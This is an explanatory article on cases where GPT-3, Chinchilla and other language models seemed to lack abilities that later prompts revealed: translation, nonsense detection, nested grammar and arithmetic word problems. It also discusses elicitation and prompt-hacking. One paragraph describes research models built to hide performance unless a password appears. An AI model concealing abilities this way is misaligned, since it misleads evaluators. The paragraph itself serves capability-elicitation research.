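# Language model abilities once judged absent that better prompting later revealed

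## What counts as a failure that prompting overturned?

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are computer programs that continue text. Since 2020, researchers and critics have published many findings that a particular model cannot do a particular thing, such as add long numbers or solve a children's puzzle. Some of those findings did not last, because the same model succeeded when somebody asked it differently or marked its answers differently. Other failures went away only with a calculator, more training or a newer model, and some remain.

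The model "could do it all along" in only some of these cases, though people often say so of all of them. In the strict sense, prompting overturns a failure only if the same unaltered model succeeds after a change in wording, answer format or scoring, and the change does not supply the answer or the method for finding it. Most of the difficulty in judging cases comes from that last condition.

### What a test measures

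A language model processes text as tokens, which are often several letters or digits long. It uses the tokens so far to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary. Software turns the scores into probabilities, picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating these steps many times to produce an answer. Training sets the model's weights, a very large set of numbers that stay the same while the model answers. Nothing in this procedure marks text as a question that needs a correct reply. A model that has had only its first stage of training might well continue "What is 48,213 + 7,659?" with another sum, because lines like that often appear on worksheets.

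Whoever tests a model chooses the prompt, the sampling settings and the scoring rule. The prompt is the text that the model has to continue. The most important sampling setting is the "temperature", which governs how often the software picks something other than the most likely token. The scoring rule can produce a failure by itself. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5 whether various numbers were prime. The March 2023 version tended to write "No" first and reason afterwards. Sometimes the reasoning correctly ended in "this is a prime number", but the answer still counted as wrong because of its first word.

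Holtzman and Tan (2025) conclude in *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* that we can evaluate a language model only together with a prompt and a method of picking tokens. They compare this to timing a program, which we can only do on a particular piece of hardware.

A zero-shot prompt contains no worked examples, such as "Translate *cheese* into French." A few-shot prompt contains a few ("sea: mer; bread: pain; cheese:"), and the model continues the pattern. A chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps that a model writes before its final answer. OpenAI's *Techniques to improve reliability* (2022) gives the example of a juggler with 16 balls, half of which are golf balls, and half of the golf balls are blue. Asked directly for the number of blue golf balls, the model answered 8. When the prompt also included "Let's think step by step", the model wrote that there were 8 golf balls and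 that half of them were blue, then answered 4.

A scaffold is software around the model, such as a program that asks the model for code, runs the code and sends back any error message for another try. Elicitation means trying to get a model's best performance by changing how one asks, runs or adapts it, as when a tester tries twenty wordings and then adds a web browser before recording a score. People who test for dangerous abilities, such as those at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), use the term often and broadly. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* includes tools, scaffolds and several copies of a model debating each other, and says the possible gain is comparable to that from multiplying the computing power used in training by five to twenty. Whether the gain came from the prompt or the tool hardly matters for AISI's purpose, since a criminal could use either,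 but it matters a good deal for deciding whether the original finding about the model was wrong.

### Who gets the credit

Holtzman and Tan make the most sweeping case for prompting, arguing that nearly every major ability credited to language models first came to light through the right prompt. Their examples are few-shot learning, chain of thought and "constitutional AI", in which a model criticises and revises its own drafts against a written list of principles and developers then train it on the revisions. Researchers did not design large models to learn from examples in a prompt, but found that they could by trying it. Holtzman and Tan also argue that the field forgets that such discoveries came from prompting. Chain of thought began as a prompting technique, came to be called "inference-time compute", and became part of the training of models such as OpenAI's o1, after which few people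 called it prompting.

Holtzman and Tan distinguish "prompt engineering", which means searching for the wording that works best on one model and one task, from "prompt science", which means making claims that could turn out false, such as that asking for steps improves accuracy on mathematics tests. They don't defend every trick that raises a score. Careful prompting also exposes weaknesses. They cite work which found that GPT-4 could decode a shift cipher (each letter moved a fixed number of places along the alphabet) but had trouble encoding the same cipher. The NeurIPS 2025 version of the paper adds their concession that prompting tells us little about models that are too small or have had too little training to respond sensibly to instructions.

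The evidence consists of three case studies and a timeline. These are a decent record of where some big discoveries came from, but they don't count negative results and mostly omit the prompts that people tried without success. The whole history could therefore be accurate even if most reported failures were real.

The opposing worry is that the person writing the prompt does part of the work. Kambhampati (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, invokes Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof but was picking up unintended cues from its questioner. Suppose someone who knows the solution keeps telling a model to try again until the right answer appears. The model may only be producing guesses, and the human is doing the selecting, perhaps without meaning to. Credit for the accuracy then belongs to the human. Kambhampati asks of any such success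 whether a person or a program did the re-prompting, who certified the final answer, and whether the prompts added knowledge about the problem or merely urged another attempt. (The essay's larger verdict, that the models of its day could not really reason or plan, belongs to the era of GPT-4. The questions have aged better.)

Trying many prompts can also produce a success by chance, even if none of them gives away the answer. Kosch and Feger (2025), in *Prompt-Hacking*, liken this to p-hacking, the practice of re-analysing data until a result looks significant. If researchers report the prompt that worked but not the forty that failed, readers cannot tell whether the result reflects a real ability or chance.

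Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, measured how often such results hold on the next model. They chose two tasks where they knew there was no effect to find. One was to estimate the share of AI-written texts among peer reviews from 2020, before chatbots were widely available, and the other was to compare food diaries. They tried 11 combinations of prompt and settings on 20 models. When a model reported an effect, they ran the same combination on the next model released. The false effect disappeared in 73.9% of cases for the peer reviews and 72.7% for the food diaries. In a further test, registered before the new model existed, it disappeared in 6 of 7 cases.

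This is good evidence that a determined person can prompt a model into a false result, and that such results tend to be limited to one model. It is weaker evidence about abilities, because a real ability might also need a peculiar wording in one model and a different wording in its successor. A prompt that fails to transfer may therefore still have revealed a real ability. Successful transfer is better evidence for an ability than failed transfer is against one. Few-shot prompting and chain of thought, as Holtzman and Tan point out, have worked across many families of large models, which is hard to attribute to luck.

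Holtzman and Tan respond to the charge of prompt-hacking by writing that "the real issue is insufficient prompt optimization." They argue that if a better prompt gives a better result, then the model running on that prompt has the ability. This seems right about the system of model and prompt together, but it cannot settle whether the *model* could do the task, because any question can be answered correctly with a prompt that contains the answer. One successful prompt is therefore not enough to show that a model has an ability, just as one failed first attempt is not enough to show that it lacks one. A usable rule has to specify which prompts are fair.

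### Four verdicts

*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) observes that researchers have mostly settled these disputes informally, with one side exhibiting a surprising failure or the other explaining away a surprising success. It distinguishes between claims that an ability is wholly absent, partly present or robustly present, which tend to get confused in such disputes. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) calls a single wrong answer "an observation rather than a diagnosis". Such an answer supports none of the three claims, because it might come from an unlucky sample, an ambiguous question or a grading program that misread the reply.

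Suppose a model, Model A, gets 48,213 + 7,659 wrong, along with most other sums of that length, and someone publishes the finding that it cannot add five-digit numbers. The cases below describe what might happen next and whether each counts as a failure that prompting overturned.

| What changes | What happens | Verdict on the finding |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt asks for steps before the answer | Model A gets new sums right | Overturned |
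| The prompt shows two other sums with their answers | Model A gets new sums right | Overturned |
| The prompt shows how to add column by column and carry | Model A gets new sums right | Assisted |
| Model A gets a calculator | The sums come out right | Assisted |
| Someone trains Model A further on thousands of sums | It gets new sums right | Assisted |
| A successor, Model B, arrives | B succeeds on the plain question; A still fails | Outgrown |
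| People make serious attempts to remove the failure | It persists | Held up |

The second and third rows both use few-shot prompts, but the prompts give different kinds of help. Two sums with answers but no working show what kind of reply the tester wants, and a model that could not add would learn very little about adding from them. A worked example with every carry written out demonstrates how to add, so success after seeing one does not show that the original finding was mistaken.

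Further training is harder to classify, because it might teach an ability or uncover one. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) defines an ability as latent if prompting or steering (adjusting a model's internal activity while it runs) can bring it out, and absent if the model needs explicit training to acquire it. Experiments show that the distinction is less clear in practice. For *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), researchers built models that perform well only when the prompt contains a password, then tried to recover the hidden performance by training them without the password. These models have the ability, but someone who doesn't know the password would report a failure in good faith. The term "assisted" leaves open whether training taught the ability or uncovered it.

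When a failure is "outgrown", meaning that a later model succeeds where an earlier one failed, whether the original claim is refuted depends on its scope. If Model B can add, that does not refute the claim that Model A cannot, but it does refute the claim that language models of this kind cannot add, provided B is built on the same principles. Many papers with negative results make the narrower claim in their results section and the broader one in their discussion.

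A finding that a model lacks an ability holds up only provisionally, because nobody can try every prompt. *The Elicitation Game*, a study of elicitation methods, refers to many cases in which people drew unsuspected abilities out of models, sometimes long after release. A finding that nobody has seriously tried to overturn counts as untested, not as having held up.

### Five controls on a claimed reversal

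Prompting has overturned a failure only if the same weights produced both the failure and the success. This has to be checked because companies update models without changing their names. Chen and colleagues used the same prompt to ask two versions of GPT-4 whether each of 1,000 numbers, half prime and half composite, was prime. The March 2023 version got 84.0% right and the June version 51.1%. GPT-3.5 improved over the same period, from 49.6% to 76.2%. If a critic had tested GPT-3.5 in March and a defender had tried a new prompt in June, the prompt would have received credit for an improvement that came from the update.

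The test items must be fresh, meaning that nobody used them to choose the prompt. Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021), in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, gave nine models prompts with five examples each and asked them to complete facts such as a person's birthplace, with up to 16 wordings for each type of fact. Wordings picked with the help of additional labelled examples beat wordings picked from the five examples alone by 5 to 7 percentage points on average. A reader who saw only the final prompt would take it for five-example learning, when many more examples had gone into choosing it. The remedy is to choose on one set of items and report on another. (The items should also be missing from the model's training data, or the test may measure memory.)

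Prompting overturns a failure only if the prompt contains neither the answer nor the method. OpenAI's guide has a borderline case. A model was given two clues, that Colonel Mustard was the only person in the observatory and that whoever held the candlestick was in the observatory, and it answered that it was impossible to tell whether Mustard had the candlestick. It answered correctly when the prompt included instructions to check each clue for relevance, combine the relevant ones, and then choose an answer. This is evidence against a claim that the model cannot combine two clues, since the prompt did not specify which clues to combine or how. But it does not count against a claim that the model cannot work out how to approach such a puzzle, because the prompt supplied the approach. A good safeguard in either case is to finalize the prompt before running it on problems whose answers its author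 does not know.

The result must beat chance, and by a wider margin when people have tried more prompts. Let F(k) be the probability that one random guesser gets k or fewer items right. If t guessers work independently, the probability that the best of them gets k or fewer right is F(k)^t. On 100 yes-or-no questions, a single guesser has roughly a 7% chance of scoring 58 or more, while the best of ten has about an even chance. Yauney and Mimno (2024), in *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning*, calculate that the best of ten averages 57.5%, so if the best of ten prompts scores 57%, it has not done better than random guessing.

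Yauney and Mimno then ran 288 experiments on small models, mostly picking the best of 200 prompts. In 255 of them, the winning prompt beat the ordinary chance level. In 56 of those (22%), it did not beat the best of as many random guessers as there were prompts. Yauney and Mimno chose weak models and hard tasks on purpose, so the share would be smaller for a strong model on an easy test. Longer tests also make high scores by luck less likely. With 1,000 questions, it takes more than 10,000 guessers before the best score among them averages 57.5%.

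Finally, the new prompt must not make the model worse at what it already did well. Early critics of GPT-3 complained that it gave straight answers to nonsense questions. Telling it to label nonsense as nonsense addresses that complaint only if it still answers sensible questions, because a model that labeled everything nonsense would pass the critics' test perfectly. A one-sided test would also have hidden the failure of the June 2023 version of GPT-4, which scored 51.1%. It called nearly every number composite, in replies that averaged 3.9 characters, down from 638.3 in the March version, so it would have scored above 99% on a test made up only of composite numbers.

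## What did early tests of GPT-3 miss?

OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020. The largest version had 175 billion weights, and OpenAI had trained it only to continue text, mostly from the internet, with no extra training in following instructions or holding a conversation. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, reported its scores on many tests with zero, one, or several dozen worked examples in the prompt. Scores usually rose with the number of examples, and the title suggests that this was because the model was learning each task from them. People outside OpenAI soon tried other prompts, and some came to doubt both that the low scores reflected the model's abilities and that it was learning the tasks from the examples.

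### Translation with two names and a colon

Nobody trained GPT-3 specifically to translate, and about 93% of the words in its training text were English. Given only a description of the task, it scored 21.2 on French to English translation, worse than earlier systems that had learned to translate without paired sentences. One example raised the score to 33.7, and 64 examples raised it to 39.2. For Romanian to English, one example raised the score from 19.9 to 38.6.

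These are BLEU scores, which measure how far a machine's translation overlaps with a human one. For each length n from one word to four, let p_n be the share of n-word sequences in the machine's output that also occur in the human translation. Then

BLEU = 100 × B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

where B is a penalty for brevity. It equals 1 if the output is at least as long as the human translation. If the output has only c words and the human translation has r, B is e^(1 − r/c). Suppose the human wrote "The minister resigned on Tuesday evening" and the machine wrote "The minister resigned Tuesday evening". All five single words match, as do three of the four pairs and one of the three triples, but neither of the two sequences of four. That last zero would give a perfectly good translation a score of zero, so researchers add up the matches over a whole test set (here about 3,000 sentences) before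 multiplying. Even excellent translations score well below 100, because most sentences have several good translations.

A model that can translate can still get a low BLEU score if it copies out the French text, or translates it correctly and then keeps writing.

In *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, Reynolds and McDonell (2021) tested a "simple colon" prompt, which replaced OpenAI's description of the task with only the label "French:" before the French sentence and "English:" on the next line. A second prompt introduced the French phrase and followed it with "the masterful French translator flawlessly translates the phrase into English". They ran both prompts and OpenAI's own format on Babbage and Curie, two smaller versions of GPT-3 that OpenAI offered to outside users.

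| Prompt | Worked examples | Babbage (BLEU) | Curie (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's format | 0 | 15.9 | 18.7 |
| OpenAI's format | 1 | 21.8 | 24.1 |
| OpenAI's format | 10 | 25.1 | 27.9 |
| Simple colon | 0 | 23.5 | 33.3 |
| Simple colon | 1 | 18.0 | 27.6 |
| Simple colon | 10 | 24.1 | 33.4 |
| Masterful translator | 0 | 26.5 | 32.9 |

Reynolds and McDonell tested French-to-English translation on Curie, a version of GPT-3. A prompt with no examples, which just labeled the French sentence and the space for its English translation, scored more than five BLEU points higher than OpenAI's prompt format with ten examples. Adding ten examples to the simpler prompt raised its score by only 0.1 points. Adding one example lowered the score, and they found from the output that the model was treating the example and the new sentence as parts of one continuing story.

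"Prompt Programming for Large Language Models" (2021) concluded that examples in a prompt often help the model locate a task it has already learned, rather than teach it the task. Translation is a good test because ten pairs of sentences contain hardly any of the vocabulary and grammar a translator needs. If the model can translate a new sentence after reading them, it must have learned nearly all of its French in training. The examples can make it clear that the next line should be an English translation, but a prompt that simply labelled the lines "French:" and "English:" did that without any examples.

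This result has limits. On Babbage, the colon prompt scored slightly lower than ten examples in OpenAI's format, though the masterful translator prompt beat both. Reynolds and McDonell could not reproduce OpenAI's published scores. For the model they took to be Curie, OpenAI had reported 31.4 with one example and 38.3 with 64. Reynolds and McDonell got 24.1 with one example and could not fit 64 into the prompt. The colon prompt therefore beat their rerun of OpenAI's format but not OpenAI's best published score. They tested only one language pair because they lacked time and money. They also report that simple format changes improved most of the GPT-3 paper's worst zero-shot prompts, but they give no figures.

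An independent test found a smaller effect. *Cedille* (2022), which introduced a French language model, used a very similar prompt ("French phrase:" and "English phrase:") and got 24.56 from Babbage, close to the earlier figure, but only 27.15 from Curie. The largest GPT-3 scored 27.70. These scores are still well above what OpenAI had reported without examples, so this kind of prompt does seem to help, even if the 33.3 does not look reliable. The smaller models in this test often repeated the text in its original language instead of translating it, which is little evidence of how well they knew French.

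*Unsupervised Neural Machine Translation with Generative Language Models Only* (2021) provides better evidence that examples can help a model identify a task it has already learned. GPT-3 first translated some sentences without examples, and those translations were then used as the worked examples in the prompt. French-to-English scores rose from 25.49 to 31.75. Because the model had produced the example translations itself, mistakes included, they could not have taught it any French that it lacked.

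Examples do more than name the task, however. Raunak, Awadalla and Menezes (2023), in *Dissecting In-Context Learning of Translations in GPTs*, damaged the examples and measured the quality of the resulting translations. Scrambling the word order of the original sentences hardly mattered, but scrambling the translations did a lot of harm. On English to German, the score of one later GPT model fell from 34.2 to 25.5 (on a different scale from BLEU). The examples seem to help mainly by showing what the output should look like. But pairing each sentence with the wrong translation also hurt, and hurt more as the number of examples grew, so the model was using the match between them too. This is compatible with Reynolds and McDonell's view, since mismatched pairs may point to some task other than translation, but "locating" then has to cover a fair amount of detail about the task.

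The low zero-shot score understated GPT-3's ability to translate French. Reynolds and McDonell ran both prompts on the same hosted model, so the higher score came from the change in prompt. The better prompt used a colon, which gave the model neither the answer nor a method for finding it.

### Questions about nonsense

In July 2020 software engineer Kevin Lacker published *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test*. He used OpenAI's suggested question-and-answer prompt, which paired five sensible questions, such as who was president of the United States in 1955, with direct answers. GPT-3 did well on trivia and on common sense about frogs and giraffes, but badly on absurd questions. It answered that the sun has one eye, that it takes two rainbows to jump from Hawaii to seventeen, and that Queen Elizabeth I was president of the United States in 1600. Lacker wrote that it didn't quite know how to say that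 a question was nonsense or "I don't know."

Every question in the prompt had a confident answer, so confident answers were the natural continuation. Nick Cammarata, who worked at OpenAI, responded by adding an introduction that described a conversation with a brilliant AI that answers normal questions and says "yo be real" to nonsense. He also included two examples of nonsense questions. The same model then replied "yo be real" to some of Lacker's questions. Lacker had warned that a different prompt could change the model's behaviour drastically, and his post links to Cammarata's demonstration. The stronger claim, that GPT-3 could not tell sense from nonsense at all, mostly came from people who repeated Lacker's examples.

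Cammarata had not tried many prompts and might have been lucky, so Arram Sabeti ran a longer test, which he described in *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense*. With Cammarata's prompt and the question "How many bonks are in a quoit?", the model gave "yo" a probability of about 36% as the first token of its answer. The next most likely token, at 17.5%, led to the answer that a quoit has two bonks. Sabeti set the temperature to zero so that the model always picked the most likely token, and he wrote a longer prompt with thirteen sample questions, five of them nonsense.

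His results were 14 of 15 nonsense questions and 29 of 36 sensible ones correctly sorted. The one piece of nonsense that got through was "How do I calculate the volume of a square?", which plenty of people would also miss. The mistakes on sensible questions are more revealing:

- "How does a computer hard drive work?" got "yo be real". Sabeti noticed that both sample questions beginning with "How" were nonsense. He added two sensible ones, about changing a tire and how a radio works, and the model then answered correctly.
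- Five of ten questions that were sensible but unanswerable, such as what Larry Page's email password was, also got "yo be real".
- Sabeti rewrote the sample nonsense as sensible questions with similar wording. "Where do rocks learn to play piano?" became "Where do people learn to play piano?", and the model called that nonsense too. It did the same to "Why does Hawaii have so many rainbows?"

The score of 29 slightly overstates how well the prompt worked. It includes the hard-drive question, which the model got right only after Sabeti changed the prompt to fix it, so the first-attempt score was 28. It also excludes the eight rewritten questions, six of which the model rejected. But the model passed some checks that a crude rule would have failed. It called a question about the eyes of a foot nonsense, and correctly answered that a chicken has two eyes and a spider eight. It was responding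 to some aspect of meaning, as well as to superficial features such as the first word and the mention of a piano.

In *Artificial neural networks today are not conscious, according to Douglas Hofstadter*, published in *The Economist* in June 2022, Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, described questions that he and his colleague David Bender had put to GPT-3. Asked when the Golden Gate Bridge was transported for the second time across Egypt, it answered October 2016. Asked what fried eggs eat for breakfast, it answered toast and fruit. Hofstadter called these answers "cluelessly clueless", meaning that the model had no idea that it had no idea, and concluded that there were no concepts behind them. His main subject was consciousness, which he thought would require a system to know its own behaviour, strengths and weaknesses well. He did not think that recognising absurd questions would be enough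 to make a system conscious.

In a reply on the forum LessWrong, a user called rictic reported that GPT-3 could often separate meaningful questions from nonsense when given a prompt very like Cammarata's. *Large Language models and the reverse turing test* (Sejnowski, 2022) compared two prompts directly. With a plain prompt describing a "highly intelligent question answering bot", GPT-3 gave a date for moving the Golden Gate Bridge across Egypt and a record time for walking across the English Channel. With one added line describing the bot as replying "Nonsense" to nonsense, it rejected both questions and still answered that the 1992 Olympics were in Barcelona. Sejnowski suggested that Hofstadter's questions had revealed more about the questioner than about the model. But he printed only a handful of exchanges, and in one of them, where the prompt also covered questions with "no clear answer",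 the model called "How tall is an ant?" nonsense, explaining that ants come in various sizes.

A defender of Hofstadter could point out that these prompts reveal that some of the questions will be nonsense, which makes the nonsense easier to identify. If one question in 1,000 is nonsense, a reader needs evidence about 9,000 times likelier to come from a nonsense question than from a sensible one to be 90% confident that a particular question is nonsense. If half the questions are nonsense, the evidence need only be nine times likelier. Crude clues, such as a sentence that mentions both a bridge and Egypt, might be enough in the second case but not in the first. So the new prompts show that GPT-3 could sort sensible questions from nonsense when warned, but they don't answer the complaint that it didn't object without a warning, which matters a great deal to anybody who uses such a model as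 a source of facts.

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, suspected the model was separating ordinary questions from unusual ones rather than sense from nonsense (Davis, 2022). To test this, he asked for one of three responses: the answer if the model knew it, "I don't know" if the question made sense but the model didn't know the answer, and "yo be real" for pure nonsense. He gave three examples and published every question he ran with this prompt.

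GPT-3 sorted some of the questions well. Asked the name of the prophet Amos's mother, it replied "I don't know", and asked the name of his pet lobster, it replied "Yo be real". But it also dismissed as nonsense questions about whether there are as many muses as planets and whether any Dutch landscape painting is within a mile of a hot dog stand. It replied that it didn't know whether Charlemagne ever smoked tobacco, whether Homer quoted the Gettysburg Address, or whether anyone in Minneapolis plays the clarinet. Of the seven answers it did give, five were right. Davis judged its performance better than chance but "certainly not reliable", and noted that the sample was small.

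Davis's wording made the task harder than Cammarata's because it asked the model to judge its own knowledge as well as the question. When Davis ran some of the same questions with rictic's two-way prompt, the model gave wrong answers to those it had previously answered with "I don't know". The "I don't know" option had therefore replaced some false answers with admissions of ignorance, but it had also led the model to admit ignorance needlessly on many other questions.

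Some of the disputed results may also have come from different versions of GPT-3. OpenAI hosted the model and kept changing it, and by 2022 the name covered versions with further training in following instructions. In March 2022, Gary Smith retried questions that GPT-3 had got wrong in January, to see whether people hired by OpenAI had since corrected the answers (*Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3*, 2022). One was whether it is safe to walk downstairs backwards with closed eyes, to which he had earlier received four contradictory replies. Hofstadter's article gives neither his prompt nor the version he used, so it is unclear whether rictic's prompt succeeded with the same weights. A change of model is less of a concern in Lacker's and Sejnowski's cases, because Cammarata replied to Lacker within weeks at most, and Sejnowski ran both the failing prompt and the successful one himself.

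Taken together, the tests overturn the claim that GPT-3 had no ability to tell sense from nonsense. They don't show that it had a robust one. (Hofstadter did later change his mind about neural networks in general, though not because of this prompt. In an interview quoted in *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*, he said that he would never have expected deep thinking from a network whose signals run in only one direction, and that this "just shows that I'm naive".)

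### Sentences inside sentences

Linguists have long treated nesting clauses inside other clauses as a hallmark of human language. A simple test of this ability uses subject-verb agreement. In "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are red", *keys* goes with *are*, and *man* goes with *holds*. To choose *holds* over *hold*, a reader has to keep track of the inner subject and ignore the other nouns.

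In *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*, Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020) tested people and an older kind of network on Italian sentences with one subject and verb nested inside another. When the inner subject and its verb were far apart, the network did worse than chance on the inner verb, while people did better than chance. In *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans*, Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues (2021) ran the test in English on four sizes of GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor. GPT-2 is a transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all current language models. They gave each model the start of a sentence and compared the probabilities it assigned to the singular and plural forms of the verb.

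The models were nearly perfect when the inner subject stood next to its verb, as in "The keys that the man holds". Inserting three words between them, such as "near the cabinets", pushed the models below chance in one condition, called PSP (plural, singular, plural), where the inner noun was singular and the other two were plural. For example, the next word after "The keys that the man near the cabinets" should be *holds*. The paper concluded that transformers have a shortcoming in recursive processing, which repeatedly applies a rule to its own results. When other researchers ran the same test on GPT-3, it did no better than chance in the PSP condition.

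Lampinen (2024), in *Can Language Models Handle Recursively Nested Grammatical Structures*, notes that the human subjects had received instructions, then 40 training trials with a different vocabulary, and feedback after every trial throughout the experiment, while the models had received only the beginning of a sentence. Lampinen points out that models learn from internet text, which includes hasty forum posts, jokes and plenty of bad grammar. Without context, nothing in the prompt indicates that a difficult sentence should be continued correctly.

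Lampinen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gave the company's 70-billion-weight Chinchilla model a short prompt before each test sentence. One kind of prompt had two grammatical sentences, both of the easy kind: "The computer that the children build is fancy" and "The chairs that the professor buys are uncomfortable". Another had eight sentences, of which only one or two had the longer structure and none came from the PSP condition. The prompts shared no nouns, verbs or prepositions with the test. Lampinen wrote three prompts of each kind and did not tune them. The table shows how often the model preferred the wrong inner verb when the inner noun was singular. It also shows how often people, after training, missed an error in the inner verb the first time they saw one in each kind of sentence.

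| Outer, inner and third noun | No prompt | Two sentences | Eight sentences | People, first encounter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singular, singular, singular | 25.3% | 4.2% | 4.4% | 14.5% |
| Singular, singular, plural | 72.0% | 7.6% | 8.0% | 32.7% |
| Plural, singular, singular | 40.8% | 5.9% | 6.2% | 61.8% |
| Plural, singular, plural (PSP) | 91.8% | 19.2% | 15.8% | 53.7% |

Adding two easy sentences to the prompt cut Chinchilla's error rate in the hardest condition from nine in ten to one in five. With those examples, it also made fewer errors in every condition than people averaged over the whole experiment. A version with only 7 billion parameters made errors on 24.6% of PSP sentences after two examples and 21.6% after eight, both below the human error rate.

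To check whether the prompt was showing the model how to do the task, Lampinen replaced the nested examples with eight sentences that contained several nouns and verbs but no nested clauses. Errors rose somewhat but stayed well below the human rate, so the prompt was mostly setting up a context of careful grammar, though examples of nesting helped a bit more. Instructions helped much less. Announcing a language comprehension study and asking for correct grammar made little difference. Presenting the sentences as examples from the linguist Noam Chomsky reduced errors in every condition but left the model below chance on PSP.

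The prompt mattered only for some sentences. When the inner noun was plural, the model was wrong at most 15% of the time even without a prompt. Lampinen proposes that the model had a fixed bias towards plural verbs, which determined its choice only when the evidence from the sentence was weak. A prompt that strengthened the expectation of good grammar could then outweigh the bias. This explanation is plausible, but he didn't test it directly.

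Lampinen then made the sentences harder. Adding two more plural phrases just before the verb raised PSP errors only to 19.5%. Adding another layer of nesting, by putting words such as "The people whom" at the front, raised them to 38.7%, still below the human rate on the easier PSP sentences. If the model had mainly been matching the verb to nearby nouns, the extra phrases beside the verb should have raised errors more than the words at the start did. A search of the model's main collection of web text found none of the test sentences. A looser search found 181 matches. Lampinen read 50 of them, of which 43 were nested sentences, and at least seven of those 43 contained grammatical errors, which fits the suggestion that models learn bad grammar along with good.

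He also re-examined the human data, which Lakretz had shared. On their first PSP sentence with a wrong inner verb after training, people missed the error 53.7% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. They seemed to improve with practice, but with 55 people seeing the condition five times each, the data were too limited to establish this (p = 0.063). The claim "unlike humans" therefore looks doubtful for untrained humans.

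The two tests still differed, because the people read Italian and looked for errors up to the end of the sentence, while the models read English and had to choose the verb at once. More importantly, Lampinen never tested GPT-2, and he notes that smaller models might gain less from a prompt. Prompting reversed Chinchilla's failure, which overturned the general claim that transformers can't handle these sentences, but it might or might not reverse the finding about GPT-2.

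A model can beat people at agreement without processing sentences as they do. Lappin (2026), in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*, accepts Lampinen's result and attributes it partly to memory. A model has perfect access to every earlier word in the sentence, whereas people have to hold the nouns in mind. Other difficult sentences fit this pattern. *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025) found that models generally struggled most with garden-path sentences, such as "The horse raced past the barn fell", which lead readers to a wrong first reading. They did better on nested sentences, where the main burden is memory.

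### Can a failed prompt show that an ability is missing?

On 17 July 2020 the pseudonymous writer Gwern, who had been experimenting heavily with GPT-3, wrote on Twitter, "Sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." Sampling means generating text from the model. Gwern added that when GPT-3 had seemed to fail, a different prompt and settings had eventually worked in the overwhelming majority of cases.

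A correct answer proves an ability only if the test would have exposed a way to produce that answer without the ability. GPT-3 replied "yo be real" to a question about rocks playing the piano, but it gave the same reply when the question was about people, so the first reply is weak evidence that it recognized nonsense. Lampinen's changes to the prompts and sentences partly tested for such shortcuts in grammar. Sabeti's rewritten questions tested for them in recognizing nonsense, with much less favorable results.

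Failure with a single prompt does not show that a model lacks an ability, but repeated failures with different prompts are evidence that it does. Suppose that a reasonable prompt would bring out an ability half the time if the model had it. Five failures with unrelated prompts would then divide the odds that the model has the ability by 32. OpenAI's researchers tried a number of phrasings for one task in the original GPT-3 paper, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. They found none that worked well, and GPT-3 scored 49.4%, where guessing gives 50%. A better wording could still exist, but this is stronger evidence that GPT-3 lacked the ability than a failure with the first prompt that came to mind.

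Prompts are rarely unrelated, so the calculation above overstates how much repeated failures show. Lampinen tried three different instructions on Chinchilla, and all three left it below chance on the hardest sentences. By that calculation, the failures should have cut the odds of an ability by a factor of eight, yet two ordinary example sentences then revealed it. The instructions shared a weakness, because a model trained only to continue text responds better to examples than to instructions. Trying a few different kinds of prompt is therefore more informative than trying many wordings of one kind. None of the prompts in these disputes asked the model to write out intermediate steps before answering, which turned out to matter a great deal for arithmetic.

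These cases don't support Gwern's "overwhelming majority" either. He gave no count of his attempts, and people remember the disputes over translation, nonsense and grammar largely because somebody found a prompt that worked.

If the maxim were an absolute rule, it would also be impossible to refute any claim that a model has an ability, because a believer could always blame the prompt. Lampinen notes that critics have made the same complaint about linguists who credit people with a perfect grasp of grammar and attribute every mistake to circumstances. He recommends that researchers report the limits of the test along with those of the model. By that standard, the evidence from Lakretz and colleagues still supports the narrower claim that GPT-2 gets one kind of nested sentence wrong when it sees no examples first.

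## Why did asking for steps raise scores on arithmetic word problems?

In 2021, arithmetic word problems looked like a serious obstacle for language models. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju et al., 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 problems that take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. One example is to find how many cookies each of 16 people gets if Beth bakes four batches of two dozen. The OpenAI researchers further trained versions of GPT-3 on 7,500 of the problems, and the largest version then solved about a third of the test problems. Accuracy rose slowly with size. The researchers estimated that a model would need 10¹⁶ weights, about 57,000 times as many as GPT-3 has, to solve 80% if the trend continued.

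Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) were more pessimistic in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, which introduced 12,500 problems from high-school competitions. The models they tested scored between 3.0% and 6.9%. They estimated by a similar extrapolation that a model would need about 10³⁵ weights to reach 40%. They called that impractical and concluded that progress would need new algorithms as well as bigger models.

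Both teams had thought of asking for steps. Cobbe and colleagues trained their models on full written solutions, with a calculator that filled in the result whenever a model wrote out a sum. When they trained a model with 6 billion weights to give only the answer, accuracy fell from 20.6% to 5.2%. Their forecast therefore already included the benefit of steps, so the later discovery that steps help could not refute it by itself.

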